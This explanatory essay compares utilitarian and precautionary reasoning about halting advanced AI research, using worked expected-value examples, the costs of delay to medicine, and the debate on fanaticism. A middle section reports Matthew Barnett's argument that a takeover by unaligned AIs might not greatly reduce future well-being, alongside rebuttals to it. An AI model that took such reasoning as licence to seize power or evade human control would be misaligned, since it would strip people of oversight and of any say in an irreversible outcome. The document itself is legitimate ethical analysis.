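# Greatest benefit or precaution: when can speculative harms justify halting research on advanced AI?

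## The greatest-good standard and the precautionary standard

Some research could bring large benefits but might also cause a catastrophe that nobody has ever observed, and someone has to decide whether that possible harm is reason enough to stop. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the most disputed case today. Supporters hope it will lead to new medicines, critics fear it will end civilisation, and some people want to halt or slow the work. A large nuclear plant or the editing of human embryos can raise a similar question.

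Two competing moral standards apply to the decision whether to halt AI research. Under the greatest-good standard, the right choice is the one expected to produce the most total well-being, counting everyone equally. Under the precautionary standard, a threat of serious harm can justify or even require protective action before anyone has proved that the harm will come. The standards often lead to the same choice, such as rejecting a technology with trivial benefits that will probably cause a disaster. They conflict when the benefits are large and probable but the disaster is improbable or of unknown probability.

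### From the greatest happiness to expected well-being

The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson (1694–1746) gave an early form of the greatest-good standard in his *Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*. Liberty Fund's *Francis Hutcheson's early formulation of the principle of "the greatest Happiness"* reprints the passage from the 1726 text. Hutcheson compared proposed actions by multiplying the happiness each would bring per person by the number of people it would reach. For example, an action that brings 5 units of happiness to each of 200 people scores 1,000, and beats one that brings 3 units to each of 300 people, which scores 900. The best action is the one that "procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". Hutcheson let the "moral Importance of Persons" make up for smaller numbers, so his version does not yet count everyone equally. But it already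 relies on forecasts, because it weighs the happiness "expected to proceed from the Action".

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English jurist who developed the greatest-good standard into a system, wrote in *A Fragment on Government* (1776) that it was a "fundamental axiom" that the greatest happiness of the greatest number is the measure of right and wrong. He probably took the phrase from an English translation of the Italian law reformer Cesare Beccaria, as the historian J. H. Burns explains in *Happiness and Utility* (2005). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) lists what Bentham thought a calculation of happiness would have to include: the intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time of a pleasure or pain, its chance of leading to more of the same, its chance of leading to its opposite, and the number of people it affects. Certainty is especially relevant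 to decisions about dangerous research because it makes the weight of an outcome depend on its likelihood. Bentham did not think anyone could complete the calculation, but he offered it as an ideal that real decisions could approximate.

John Stuart Mill gave the doctrine its best-known statement in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he wrote that actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". He specified that this meant "the greatest amount of happiness altogether", not the agent's own, and he extended the standard to all sentient creatures, as far as the nature of things allows.

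People still use the slogan about the greatest number, but it combines two goals that can conflict, benefiting the most people and producing the most happiness. Suppose a measure gives 1 unit of happiness to each of 900 people and takes 20 units from each of 100 others. Most people gain, but total happiness falls by 1,100 units, because the minority loses 2,000 and the majority gains only 900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* calls the slogan misleading for this reason.

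Bentham himself eventually came to the same view. In 1822 he still defended the phrase "greatest number", arguing that one person's happiness is always liable to compete with another's, so a government cannot simply promise the greatest happiness of all. By 1829 he had dropped the phrase. He now argued that counting only the majority's feelings can leave the community as a whole with less happiness than before. Burns recounts his examples of the Catholics of Great Britain and the Protestants of Ireland, minorities whom the majority in each country could be allowed to enslave under a greatest-number rule. Bentham then preferred the term "the greatest happiness principle" alone.

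Dropping the "greatest number" does not make a minority safe. The greatest-good standard can still justify a policy under which some people lose everything, provided that their losses are counted and others gain enough for the total to rise.

Later utilitarians mostly speak of well-being, and they specify whether they mean the total or the average. Many of them found "happiness" too narrow because they wanted to count the satisfaction of desires, or friendship and knowledge, as well as pleasure. The choice between total and average matters whenever a decision changes how many people there are. Ten billion people at a well-being level of 6 have a higher total than five billion at a level of 8, but a lower average.

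They also speak of *expected* well-being, since a decision-maker has to choose before the results are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the classic utilitarians the view that an act's actual consequences make it right or wrong. That may do for a verdict in hindsight. It is no help to someone who must decide this year whether a laboratory may go on with its work. For that purpose one needs the expected value of each option, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

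Expected value = (probability₁ × value₁) + (probability₂ × value₂) + …

Under the greatest-good standard, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, with no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 100 lives. The expected value of stopping the research is calculated the same way. A death that happens because a cure never arrived counts as much as a death caused by the research, so the standard has no built-in preference for continuing or stopping.

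### The precautionary principle in two texts

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a threat of serious harm can justify or require protective action before the harm is proven. The English name translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which West German lawmakers adopted in the 1970s to combat dying forests and polluted seas, when the evidence on the suspected substances was still inconclusive. Two later texts show much of the range of these rules.

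The milder one is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This is a modest demand, because it rules out only one excuse for inaction. A government may still decline to act because the threat is minor, because the measure costs more than it is worth, or because it lacks the means, since states are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities". The rest of the declaration supports this reading. Principle 3 affirms a right to development, and Principle 11 warns that some countries' environmental standards could impose unwarranted costs on others.

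The stronger text came out of a meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators there, including Konrad von Moltke, who had introduced the German concept to British readers ten years earlier. The statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public.

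The differences are large. Rio requires the threatened damage to be serious or irreversible, whereas the Wingspread statement applies to any threat of harm. Rio limits the response to cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement has no such limit, and its drafters complained that cost-benefit analysis gives new products the benefit of the doubt. Principle 15 addresses only states and concerns the environment, while the Wingspread statement also addresses companies, scientists and private individuals and covers "all human endeavors". Only the Wingspread statement shifts the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to carry out an activity has to show that it is harmless. Under Rio, those who want to restrict the activity still have to make a case, though an incomplete one may be enough.

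Neither text requires a ban. The Wingspread statement calls for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, "including no action", which makes stopping an option but does not favor it. A strict precautionary rule goes further than both texts and forbids an activity for as long as a catastrophe remains a real possibility. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that such rules overlook the harm precautions themselves can do.

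### What a halt is, and what makes a harm speculative

A *halt* stops research indefinitely. A *pause* stops it for a fixed period, such as six months, or until some condition is met. *Pacing* slows research without stopping it, for instance by capping how fast a laboratory may scale up its experiments.

Pacing and a short pause mostly delay the benefits, while a halt gives them up for as long as it lasts, possibly for good. Whether a stop is a pause or a halt also depends on the condition for resuming. A stop until the developers have run specified tests is a pause, but a stop until they have proved that no catastrophe can happen may amount to a halt, because no amount of testing could prove that. The Wingspread burden of proof, read literally, could have the same effect.

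A *speculative harm* is one that nobody has observed, that people infer from theory, models or early signs, and that has no agreed probability. Such a harm may still be plausible, and even likely. The harm from tobacco isn't speculative, because doctors can count the deaths. Nor is the risk that a new bridge will collapse, because engineers know how often bridges of its type fail and can use that record to estimate the risk. There are no casualties or earlier cases to count for a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. People fear that it could cause an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Nobody could calculate how often such catastrophes happen from past cases, because humanity could not go through a series of them.

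According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project on ethics, Sunstein thinks one of the hardest cases for precautionary thinking is an activity that has significant benefits but could also lead to a catastrophe whose probability is difficult or impossible to specify. Economists call this last condition "uncertainty" and use "risk" only when the probabilities are known.

The two precautionary texts do not fit such cases perfectly. Most of the harms that troubled the people at Wingspread were already visible, including asthma, cancer, birth defects, vanishing species and a thinning ozone layer. Scientists had not settled which substances and activities were to blame. In a speculative catastrophe, the harm itself is uncertain because it has not appeared. Ethics Unwrapped notes that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only once the evidence for a threat passes some threshold.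 It is doubtful whether the evidence about AI does, so someone who wants to stop research on precautionary grounds has to say how much evidence is enough.

### A worked example

Suppose that a technology has a 99.9% chance of saving 1 million lives and a 0.1% chance of killing 100 million people. Count every life equally and leave everything else out. The expected gain from going ahead is

(0.999 × 1,000,000) − (0.001 × 100,000,000) = 999,000 − 100,000 = 899,000 lives.

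Stopping neither saves nor kills anyone, so it scores zero, and the greatest-good standard favors proceeding. A strict precautionary rule requires stopping, because a disaster with 100 million dead remains possible. The Wingspread burden of proof also favors stopping, since a developer who admits to a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster has hardly shown that the technology is harmless. Principle 15, if it applies beyond the environment to this case, is less decisive. The damage is plainly serious, so scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying preventive measures. But supporters of a halt would still have to argue that it is "cost-effective" when it gives up 999,000 expected lives.

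The 899,000 is an average of two possible outcomes and will never itself occur. Either a million people live who would have died, or 100 million die. Someone can accept the arithmetic and still object to the gamble if they think an average is the wrong guide when one outcome is a disaster on that scale.

Now raise the possible deaths to 1 billion and leave the probabilities alone:

(0.999 × 1,000,000) − (0.001 × 1,000,000,000) = 999,000 − 1,000,000 = −1,000 lives.

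The expected value is now slightly negative, so the greatest-good standard also supports stopping. The break-even point is 999 million deaths. The greatest-good standard therefore does not always favour technology. A person who judges research purely by its expected benefits can end up demanding a halt, even when catastrophe is very unlikely and success is almost certain.

The two standards still reach this verdict for different reasons, so they diverge if the benefits grow large enough. If the technology would save 2 million lives, its expected value rises to +998,000, and the greatest-good standard again favors proceeding. The strict rule still requires a halt, since no benefit, however large, removes the possibility of the disaster. Much of the disagreement is about whether benefits can ever justify a risk of that size.

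The example is also simpler than real life because it supplies the probability. In the case with 1 billion possible deaths, lowering the estimate from 0.1% to 0.05% gives an expected gain of 499,500 lives, while raising it to 0.2% gives an expected loss of 1,002,000. The result in the first case is less sensitive to the probability, but an estimate of 1% makes it negative too. Informed people can disagree about the probability of a speculative harm by far more than a factor of ten, and they would then get different answers from the same calculation. A precautionary rule doesn't need an exact probability, but it does need a judgement that the threat is real, because otherwise it would forbid almost everything.

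Judging a proposed halt therefore means first counting the benefits it would prevent, testing whether the feared harm is credible enough to consider, applying a precautionary rule, and calculating how much risk the benefits can justify. The remaining steps are to choose between a halt, a delay and conditions on the research, to decide who may impose the risk on everyone else, and to compare the proposal with earlier halts of research.

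## Counting the benefits a halt would forgo

To count the benefits a halt would forgo, we have to decide whose benefits to include and then estimate how much of that good the halt would really prevent. Both steps can change the result enormously. If we count only people alive today, a ten-year halt may mean millions of deaths that could have been prevented. That loss may be tiny compared with the risk the halt reduces if we also count everyone who might live over the next billion years.

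There are two main views about whose well-being to count. The *total view* sums well-being over all lives, including those that exist only because of our choice. On the *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Suppose a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy. The total view counts the happiness the child would have had as a loss, but the person-affecting view does not, because there is no child to miss out.

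### Future lives and the case for safety over speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), calculated how many lives a delay in technology could cost on the total view. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could one day settle other stars and use their energy, which now goes to waste, to support happy lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom estimated that a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support

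(10¹³ × 10⁴²) ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time.

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second by Bostrom's calculation. For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, he repeats the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star and gets a loss of more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives per second. The inputs are guesses, but his argument depends only on the results being huge.

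Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though they seem to favor the fastest possible progress. A delay loses some of the billions of years for which galaxies last, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all of them. Suppose that the settled supercluster would flourish equally in each of 1 billion years. A delay of 10 million years would then lose 1% of the total, the same as the expected loss from one extra percentage point of existential risk. Because galaxies last for several billion years, Bostrom says that a one-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause would lose one hundred-millionth of the future, so it would increase the expected total if it lowered the risk by more than one in 100 million.

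On this view, a pause is justified only if it lowers the risk. If it leaves the danger unchanged, or allows more time for other disasters to happen, it wastes 10²⁹ potential lives per second for no benefit. A permanent halt is also much harder to defend than a long pause. If settling the stars requires the forbidden technology, a permanent halt would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose most of its potential.

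### What delay costs people alive today

Bostrom also considered a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, which does not count unborn people. On this view, extinction would be bad because it would shorten the lives of people already alive. The 6 billion people alive in 2003 would lose about 40 years each on average, or 240 billion years in total. He placed this loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so a person-affecting utilitarian should treat existential risk as very important but not as the only thing that matters.

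The balance shifts again if some people alive today could live to benefit from advanced technology. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs, such as a way to halt ageing, below 1%. If these come, people who live to see them may gain enormously, but anyone who dies even a year too early would miss those gains. On the total view, safety takes priority whenever it conflicts with speed, but the person-affecting view requires weighing the risk that people die of old age while they wait against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe.

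Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works through the person-affecting view in detail. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, since about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He expects that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health. On these assumptions, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

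At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people, or roughly 7.5% of the world's population, would die during a ten-year pause. On the extreme assumption that superintelligence would have saved all of them, the pause would lose 7.5% of the people whom the person-affecting view counts. On the total view, it would lose one hundred-millionth of the possible future, a share millions of times smaller.

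The benefits a halt would forgo also depend on how good life could become. Bostrom remarked in 2003 that Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, but thought that future technology might offer better ways to turn resources into well-being. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic analysis of what advanced AI could do to human welfare, shows that with a realistic aversion to risk, it is worth investing in reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe even if that risk is low. The result reverses only if there is no ceiling on how much well-being a person can have at any one time, because the best outcomes can then become good enough to outweigh extinction. The analysis shows that a promise of abundance has limited weight if people soon get all the good they can from extra wealth, but it concerns spending on safety, so it does not show that a halt would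 be worth the benefits forgone.

### Whether a future without humans would be a loss

Bostrom treats an existential catastrophe as the loss of nearly all future value. This assumption fits a giant asteroid impact, which could leave nobody to build a civilisation afterwards. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that the assumption may not fit an AI takeover, because the AIs that replaced humanity could themselves settle other star systems.

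An impartial utilitarian would have to count the well-being in that AI civilisation, because a being counts if it is conscious, or on some versions of the theory if it has preferences, whatever its species. The loss from a takeover is therefore the difference in well-being between the future humans would have made and the one the AIs would make. Barnett sees no clear reason to expect more well-being in the human future.

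One possible reason is that "unaligned" AIs, those that do not share human preferences, might not be conscious. Barnett answers that consciousness is probably not a rare accident, because it seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. Several leading theories also explain consciousness through kinds of information processing that machines could perform. Even an AI with a pointless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might feel satisfaction when it succeeds.

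Another possible reason is that humans, or AIs that share their preferences, would deliberately fill the universe with happy beings. Barnett thinks few people want to do this. Most want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and many would rather preserve nature than use it to support more minds. AIs that learn from human writing may also absorb human moral ideas without sharing every human preference.

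He concludes that, on the total view, making AIs share human preferences has uncertain value and may be roughly neutral, so a delay for that purpose has no clear utilitarian justification. He does not welcome extinction, which would kill everyone alive, but thinks it would not be far worse than the same billions dying of ageing over several decades. In his opinion, a long delay is clearly worthwhile only for people who value the survival of the human species for its own sake. Such people would postpone a cure for ageing by 100 years, and let billions die early, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

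Barnett's conclusion follows only if the expected value of an AI civilisation is extremely close to that of a human one, or higher. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth 99% as much. A takeover would then destroy only 1% of the future's value, but by the earlier arithmetic, removing one percentage point of takeover risk would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years. People can therefore agree with Barnett that AIs would count morally but reject his conclusion if they have even a modest reason to expect more well-being from humans.

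The best such reason is that, with the same computing power, beings who aim to create well-being would probably create far more of it than beings who produce it as a by-product of other goals. Some humans already have that aim, and others might adopt it after long reflection. Nobody knows whether an AI that had seized power would have or adopt it. Barnett is right that committed utilitarians are rare, but a small minority with enough resources could produce most of the well-being in a human future. He could reply that selfish pleasure counts as much as any other kind, and that some AIs may be more utilitarian than people. Neither reply shows that the two futures have equal expected well-being, and he calls the question open in both directions.

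Barnett also quotes a warning from AI researcher Paul Christiano that people who trust our AI successors tend to picture them as children. Christiano thinks picturing them as corporations would be just as accurate, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in search of profit. Barnett answers that such an AI could still be conscious and enjoy its work, which is possible but a weak basis for an irreversible decision.

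Ignorance about machine consciousness can be a reason to wait. Humanity could hand over power to AIs later if they proved to be worthy successors, while a takeover would probably be final. A pause therefore has *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. This argument works only if people would use the time to study machine consciousness and act on what they learned. If a pause only made AIs more obedient to human interests, it could prevent a better future as easily as a worse one.

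*Eigenism* (2026), an essay on ethics for humans and AIs, offers a more radical answer. If digital minds cost less to run than humans and are easier to keep content, adding up well-being implies that humanity should replace itself with them. The essay compares this to the Repugnant Conclusion, philosopher Derek Parfit's term for the implication that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. It rejects adding up well-being and gives the most weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to their community, so millions of copies of one mind add little. This gives humanity a reason to protect itself, but anyone who accepts it has abandoned the greatest-good standard and can no longer use Bostrom's enormous totals to defend a pause.

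### A formula for the cost of delay

People who object to slowing AI usually talk about patients rather than distant galaxies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, claimed that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. He described deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented as a form of murder. Whether a forgone benefit counts as a harm is a separate moral question. He named car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could reduce, but did not estimate how many lives it would save or when.

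A simple formula gives a rough estimate:

Deaths from delay = deaths per year × share AI would avert × probability that it succeeds × years of delay

Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year. Suppose that AI would avert 10% of them if it succeeded, and that it has a 50% chance of success. One year of delay then costs

62 million × 0.10 × 0.50 × 1 = 3.1 million deaths.

A six-month pause would cost about 1.55 million, and a ten-year halt about 31 million. The 10% and the 50% are only illustrations, and other assumptions give very different results:

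| Assumption about AI medicine | Share of deaths averted | Probability of success | Deaths per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1% | 20% | 124,000 |
| Worked example | 10% | 50% | 3.1 million |
| Optimistic | 50% | 80% | 24.8 million |

The optimistic estimate is 200 times the pessimistic one. Even the pessimistic estimate implies a serious loss, so supporters of a halt cannot assume that delay is harmless.

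The deaths would come after the halt, in the years when the treatments would have reached patients if the research had continued. Because everyone dies eventually, averting a death only postpones it. The formula gives the same weight to a treatment that adds two years to an 85-year-old's life as to one that adds 70 years to a child's.

Bostrom's estimates of the benefits forgone are so high largely because he expects AI to postpone deaths for a very long time. He assumes that medicine after superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If AI brings better drugs but does not stop ageing, each death averted adds years or decades of life instead of centuries.

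The formula also leaves out deaths that advanced AI could cause without ending civilisation, for instance by helping terrorists make biological weapons. A full count would subtract these deaths from the lives AI saves.

### What AI-designed drugs have shown so far

The number of deaths per year is the most certain part of the formula. Many of those deaths occur because people lack treatments that already exist, and discovering new ones will not help them much. The share of deaths that AI could avert is far less certain, and the best direct evidence comes from patient trials of drugs designed with AI.

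The most complete example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's biological target and design the molecule. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reported that in a trial with 71 patients, the drug increased the amount of air patients could force out of their lungs by 98.4 millilitres. This was the average for the group on the highest dose, while patients on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç, tarihte ilk kez onay öncesi*, a Turkish news report. The difference between the groups was therefore 118.7 millilitres.

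The result is promising, but the trial was small, and better lung function does not show how much longer patients will live. The disease kills about 40,000 Americans a year, according to DonanımHaber. Averting 10% of the world's deaths, or 6.2 million a year, would take complete cures for about 155 diseases that each kill that many people.

The drug closest to American approval would barely affect the death count. Zasocitinib is a pill for psoriasis, a skin disease that is rarely fatal. More than half of the participants in two late-stage trials had clear or almost clear skin by week 16, according to Talent500's *Takeda's AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results*. The greatest-good standard would count this benefit, but a formula based on deaths leaves it out. It is also disputed whether AI discovered the drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that its discoverer,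 Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and that there is no agreed threshold for calling a drug "AI-discovered".

As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). China has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19, according to Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. Its developers started with a library of 49 billion compounds, which a chemical screening method reduced to just over 100 candidates. An AI model cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine proved highly active. This account comes from the developers through Chinese state media, so independent data would make it more convincing. It suggests that AI can save a great deal of laboratory work on a drug that people then test as usual.

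### How often the drugs succeed

Most experimental drugs fail. According to FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI reproduces, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. About 33% of those pass Phase 2, which looks for early signs that the drug works, and 25% to 30% of the remaining drugs pass Phase 3, which tests them on hundreds or thousands of patients. At these rates, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials reach an application for approval.

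AI may be improving drugs' odds of passing clinical trials. IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services, cites a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis in which AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1 80% to 90% of the time and Phase 2 about 40% of the time. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a Phase 2 rate of 45% for companies built around AI, against 29% for the whole industry, though the data are limited. If Phase 3 results stay the same, 8 to 12 of every 100 drugs would reach an application at these rates.

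The advantage in Phase 2 is uncertain because it depends on the comparison. A success rate of 40% is higher than 29% or 33%, but IntuitionLabs describes it as comparable to historical averages. The paper on rentosertib itself reported that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as others. Phase 2 is where a drug has to start working in patients, and a well-designed molecule won't work if the theory of the disease is wrong. In August 2025, the company Schrödinger also stopped work on an experimental drug after the treatment killed two patients.

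Drug companies seem to share these doubts. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) found that several partnerships announced in 2025 at more than $5 billion each included upfront payments of only 2%. The companies pay the rest only if the drugs succeed, so the headline figures are weak evidence of how many lives anyone expects to save.

None of these rates can replace the 50% in the formula, because they apply to a single drug. The 50% is the probability that AI as a whole averts a given share of deaths, through many drugs and other means. Even at a 10% success rate, a thousand attempts would produce about 100 drugs. But the trial record so far gives no reason to think that AI has removed the main obstacle, which is finding out what works in the human body.

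### Why trials limit the speed of cures

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, which shows why the date of a cure matters but is not evidence that AI will bring it forward. He gave fuller reasons in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he predicted that highly capable AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. His forecast is informed, but his company sells AI, and no clinical result yet supports progress on that scale.

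Clinical trials make the deadline tight. Phase 1 takes several months, Phase 2 between several months and two years, and Phase 3 between one and four years. Together they take roughly two to seven years, not counting the regulator's review. A drug on the slower path would have to enter trials by 2029 to finish them by 2036. Amodei has argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so trials of a powerful drug could be faster. He may be right, but detecting a rare side effect still takes many patients, and testing a treatment meant to prevent a disease for decades takes a long time.

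So far AI has mostly shortened the work before clinical trials. Singh reports that rentosertib took 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a candidate drug, compared with three to four years by traditional methods. The developers of Mprosevir needed three and a half years to go from discovering the candidate to finishing trials.

Long drug trials postpone the loss from a halt but do not by themselves reduce it. Suppose that every drug needs six years of testing. If a one-year halt makes every future drug start its trials a year late, patients get each drug a year late, and the formula's full loss still applies six years from now. The loss shrinks when trials are the bottleneck. If AI finds promising molecules faster than hospitals can test them, candidates will wait in a queue. Doctors could work through the queue during a halt, and patients would lose much less than a year.

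### What would continue during a halt

The formula overstates the loss from a halt if other research could deliver the same benefits. Its second factor should therefore be the share of deaths that only the halted research would prevent. In the worked example, if existing and specialised AI could prevent half of the 10% of deaths on the same schedule, a one-year halt would result in about 1.55 million deaths instead of 3.1 million. If it could prevent four-fifths, the figure would be 620,000.

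The drugs described above show that AI does not have to be superintelligent to help medicine. Insilico used its own platform for drug discovery, and the Mprosevir team used AI to screen molecules. If a halt covered only the largest general-purpose systems, researchers could keep using and improving such tools.

Existing AI could also keep producing economic gains during a halt. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, with the least experienced workers gaining the most. The assistant used a model much older than today's frontier systems, so a halt now would not remove this benefit. It's harder to say how much the extra output improves well-being. Higher productivity can pay for better hospitals, but part of the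 money goes to people who are already rich and gain little from more of it.

Nobody can tell from today's drugs and office tools how much superintelligence would add. Bostrom hopes for treatments that regrow neurons lost to Alzheimer's and make old people young again, which no specialised system is close to providing. If those hopes are realistic, most of the medical benefit depends on the research that a halt would stop. But they are predictions about a system that does not exist, and they need as much evidence as predictions of disaster do.

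The benefits forgone also depend on the scope of the halt. Bostrom describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, for a global ban covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Such a ban could also reach medical research, because drug companies use graphics processors of the type that train general-purpose AI. DonanımHaber reports that Eli Lilly, for example, announced a computer with more than 1,000 of these processors for designing drugs. Unless the ban exempted such work, it would prevent some of the benefits that specialised AI could provide.

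Amodei's own proposal would forgo fewer benefits than a halt. Despite his hopes for medicine, he wants companies to slow the improvement of their models, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. By the worked example, 6.2 million lives would be lost if every medical benefit arrived two years late. But Amodei wants companies to keep training models during that time, and they could apply their existing models to medicine, so many of the benefits might not be delayed by the full two years.

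## Deciding whether a speculative harm is credible enough to count

If a delay could lead to millions of deaths, the harm it is supposed to prevent has to be more than imaginable, but it is hard to say how credible that harm must be. If every imaginable harm counts, the largest one decides every question, however improbable it is. Requiring proof, however, would exclude any warning about a catastrophe that can happen only once.

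### If every imaginable harm counts

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagined a thief who has forgotten his gun. The thief asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). So the thief offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for a wallet that is worth only one. The expected gain is

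(10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸) − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal maximises expected value, so he hands over his wallet. More scepticism would not have changed his decision, because the thief could have promised a larger reward.

The same problem can arise in disputes about research. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ future lives per century must count a one-in-10²⁰ chance of losing a single such century as an expected loss of 10¹⁸ lives, more than 100 million times the number of people alive today. A crank who claims that a new battery will doom humanity could then stop all work on batteries, and an opponent could reverse the calculation by claiming that only the battery will save us from something worse. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) presents a version without magic, in which a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint and bases his case on plausible facts about the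 long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it.

Philosophers call the view behind Pascal's choice *fanaticism*. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that any chance of a benefit, however tiny, is better than a certain modest benefit if the possible benefit is large enough. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) gives the version that matters for halting research, which is that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

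Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to reject this, though most people want to. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks sensible. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

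Anyone who refuses the last ticket must accept either that some slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the benefit, however large, or that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. The same argument applies to losses. A 99.9% chance of losing 10 million lives seems worse than the certain loss of 1 million, and a slightly smaller chance of losing 100 million seems worse still. After enough of these steps, an almost impossible disaster seems worse than the certain death of a million people.

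Wilkinson warns against rejecting an argument about small probabilities just because its conclusion seems absurd, since people judge small probabilities badly. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Somebody who dismisses a 1% risk of disaster is therefore probably making an ordinary mistake rather than resisting fanaticism.

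Fanatics also face problems. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), describes a game in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. If the game ends after one flip, it creates 2 happy lives, after two flips 4, after three 8, and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite, because every possible result adds 1 to the sum (½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …). A fanatic will therefore prefer a new game to any result a game has produced. Suppose she owns a slightly better game, which adds one life to every result. Once she sees its result, she will pay $100 to swap that result for the ordinary game. She can foresee this, so she pays $50 in advance to rule out the swap, even though she could keep the better game for free by declining to swap.

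Kosonen considers the debate unresolved. People deciding whether to halt research cannot wait for philosophers to settle it, and they need some way to choose which possible disasters to count.

### If only proven harms count

In January 1986, engineers including Roger Boisjoly warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, points out that they had no large statistical trials to support them. NASA launched anyway, and seven people died. A rule that counts only proven harms would have excluded the engineers' warning.

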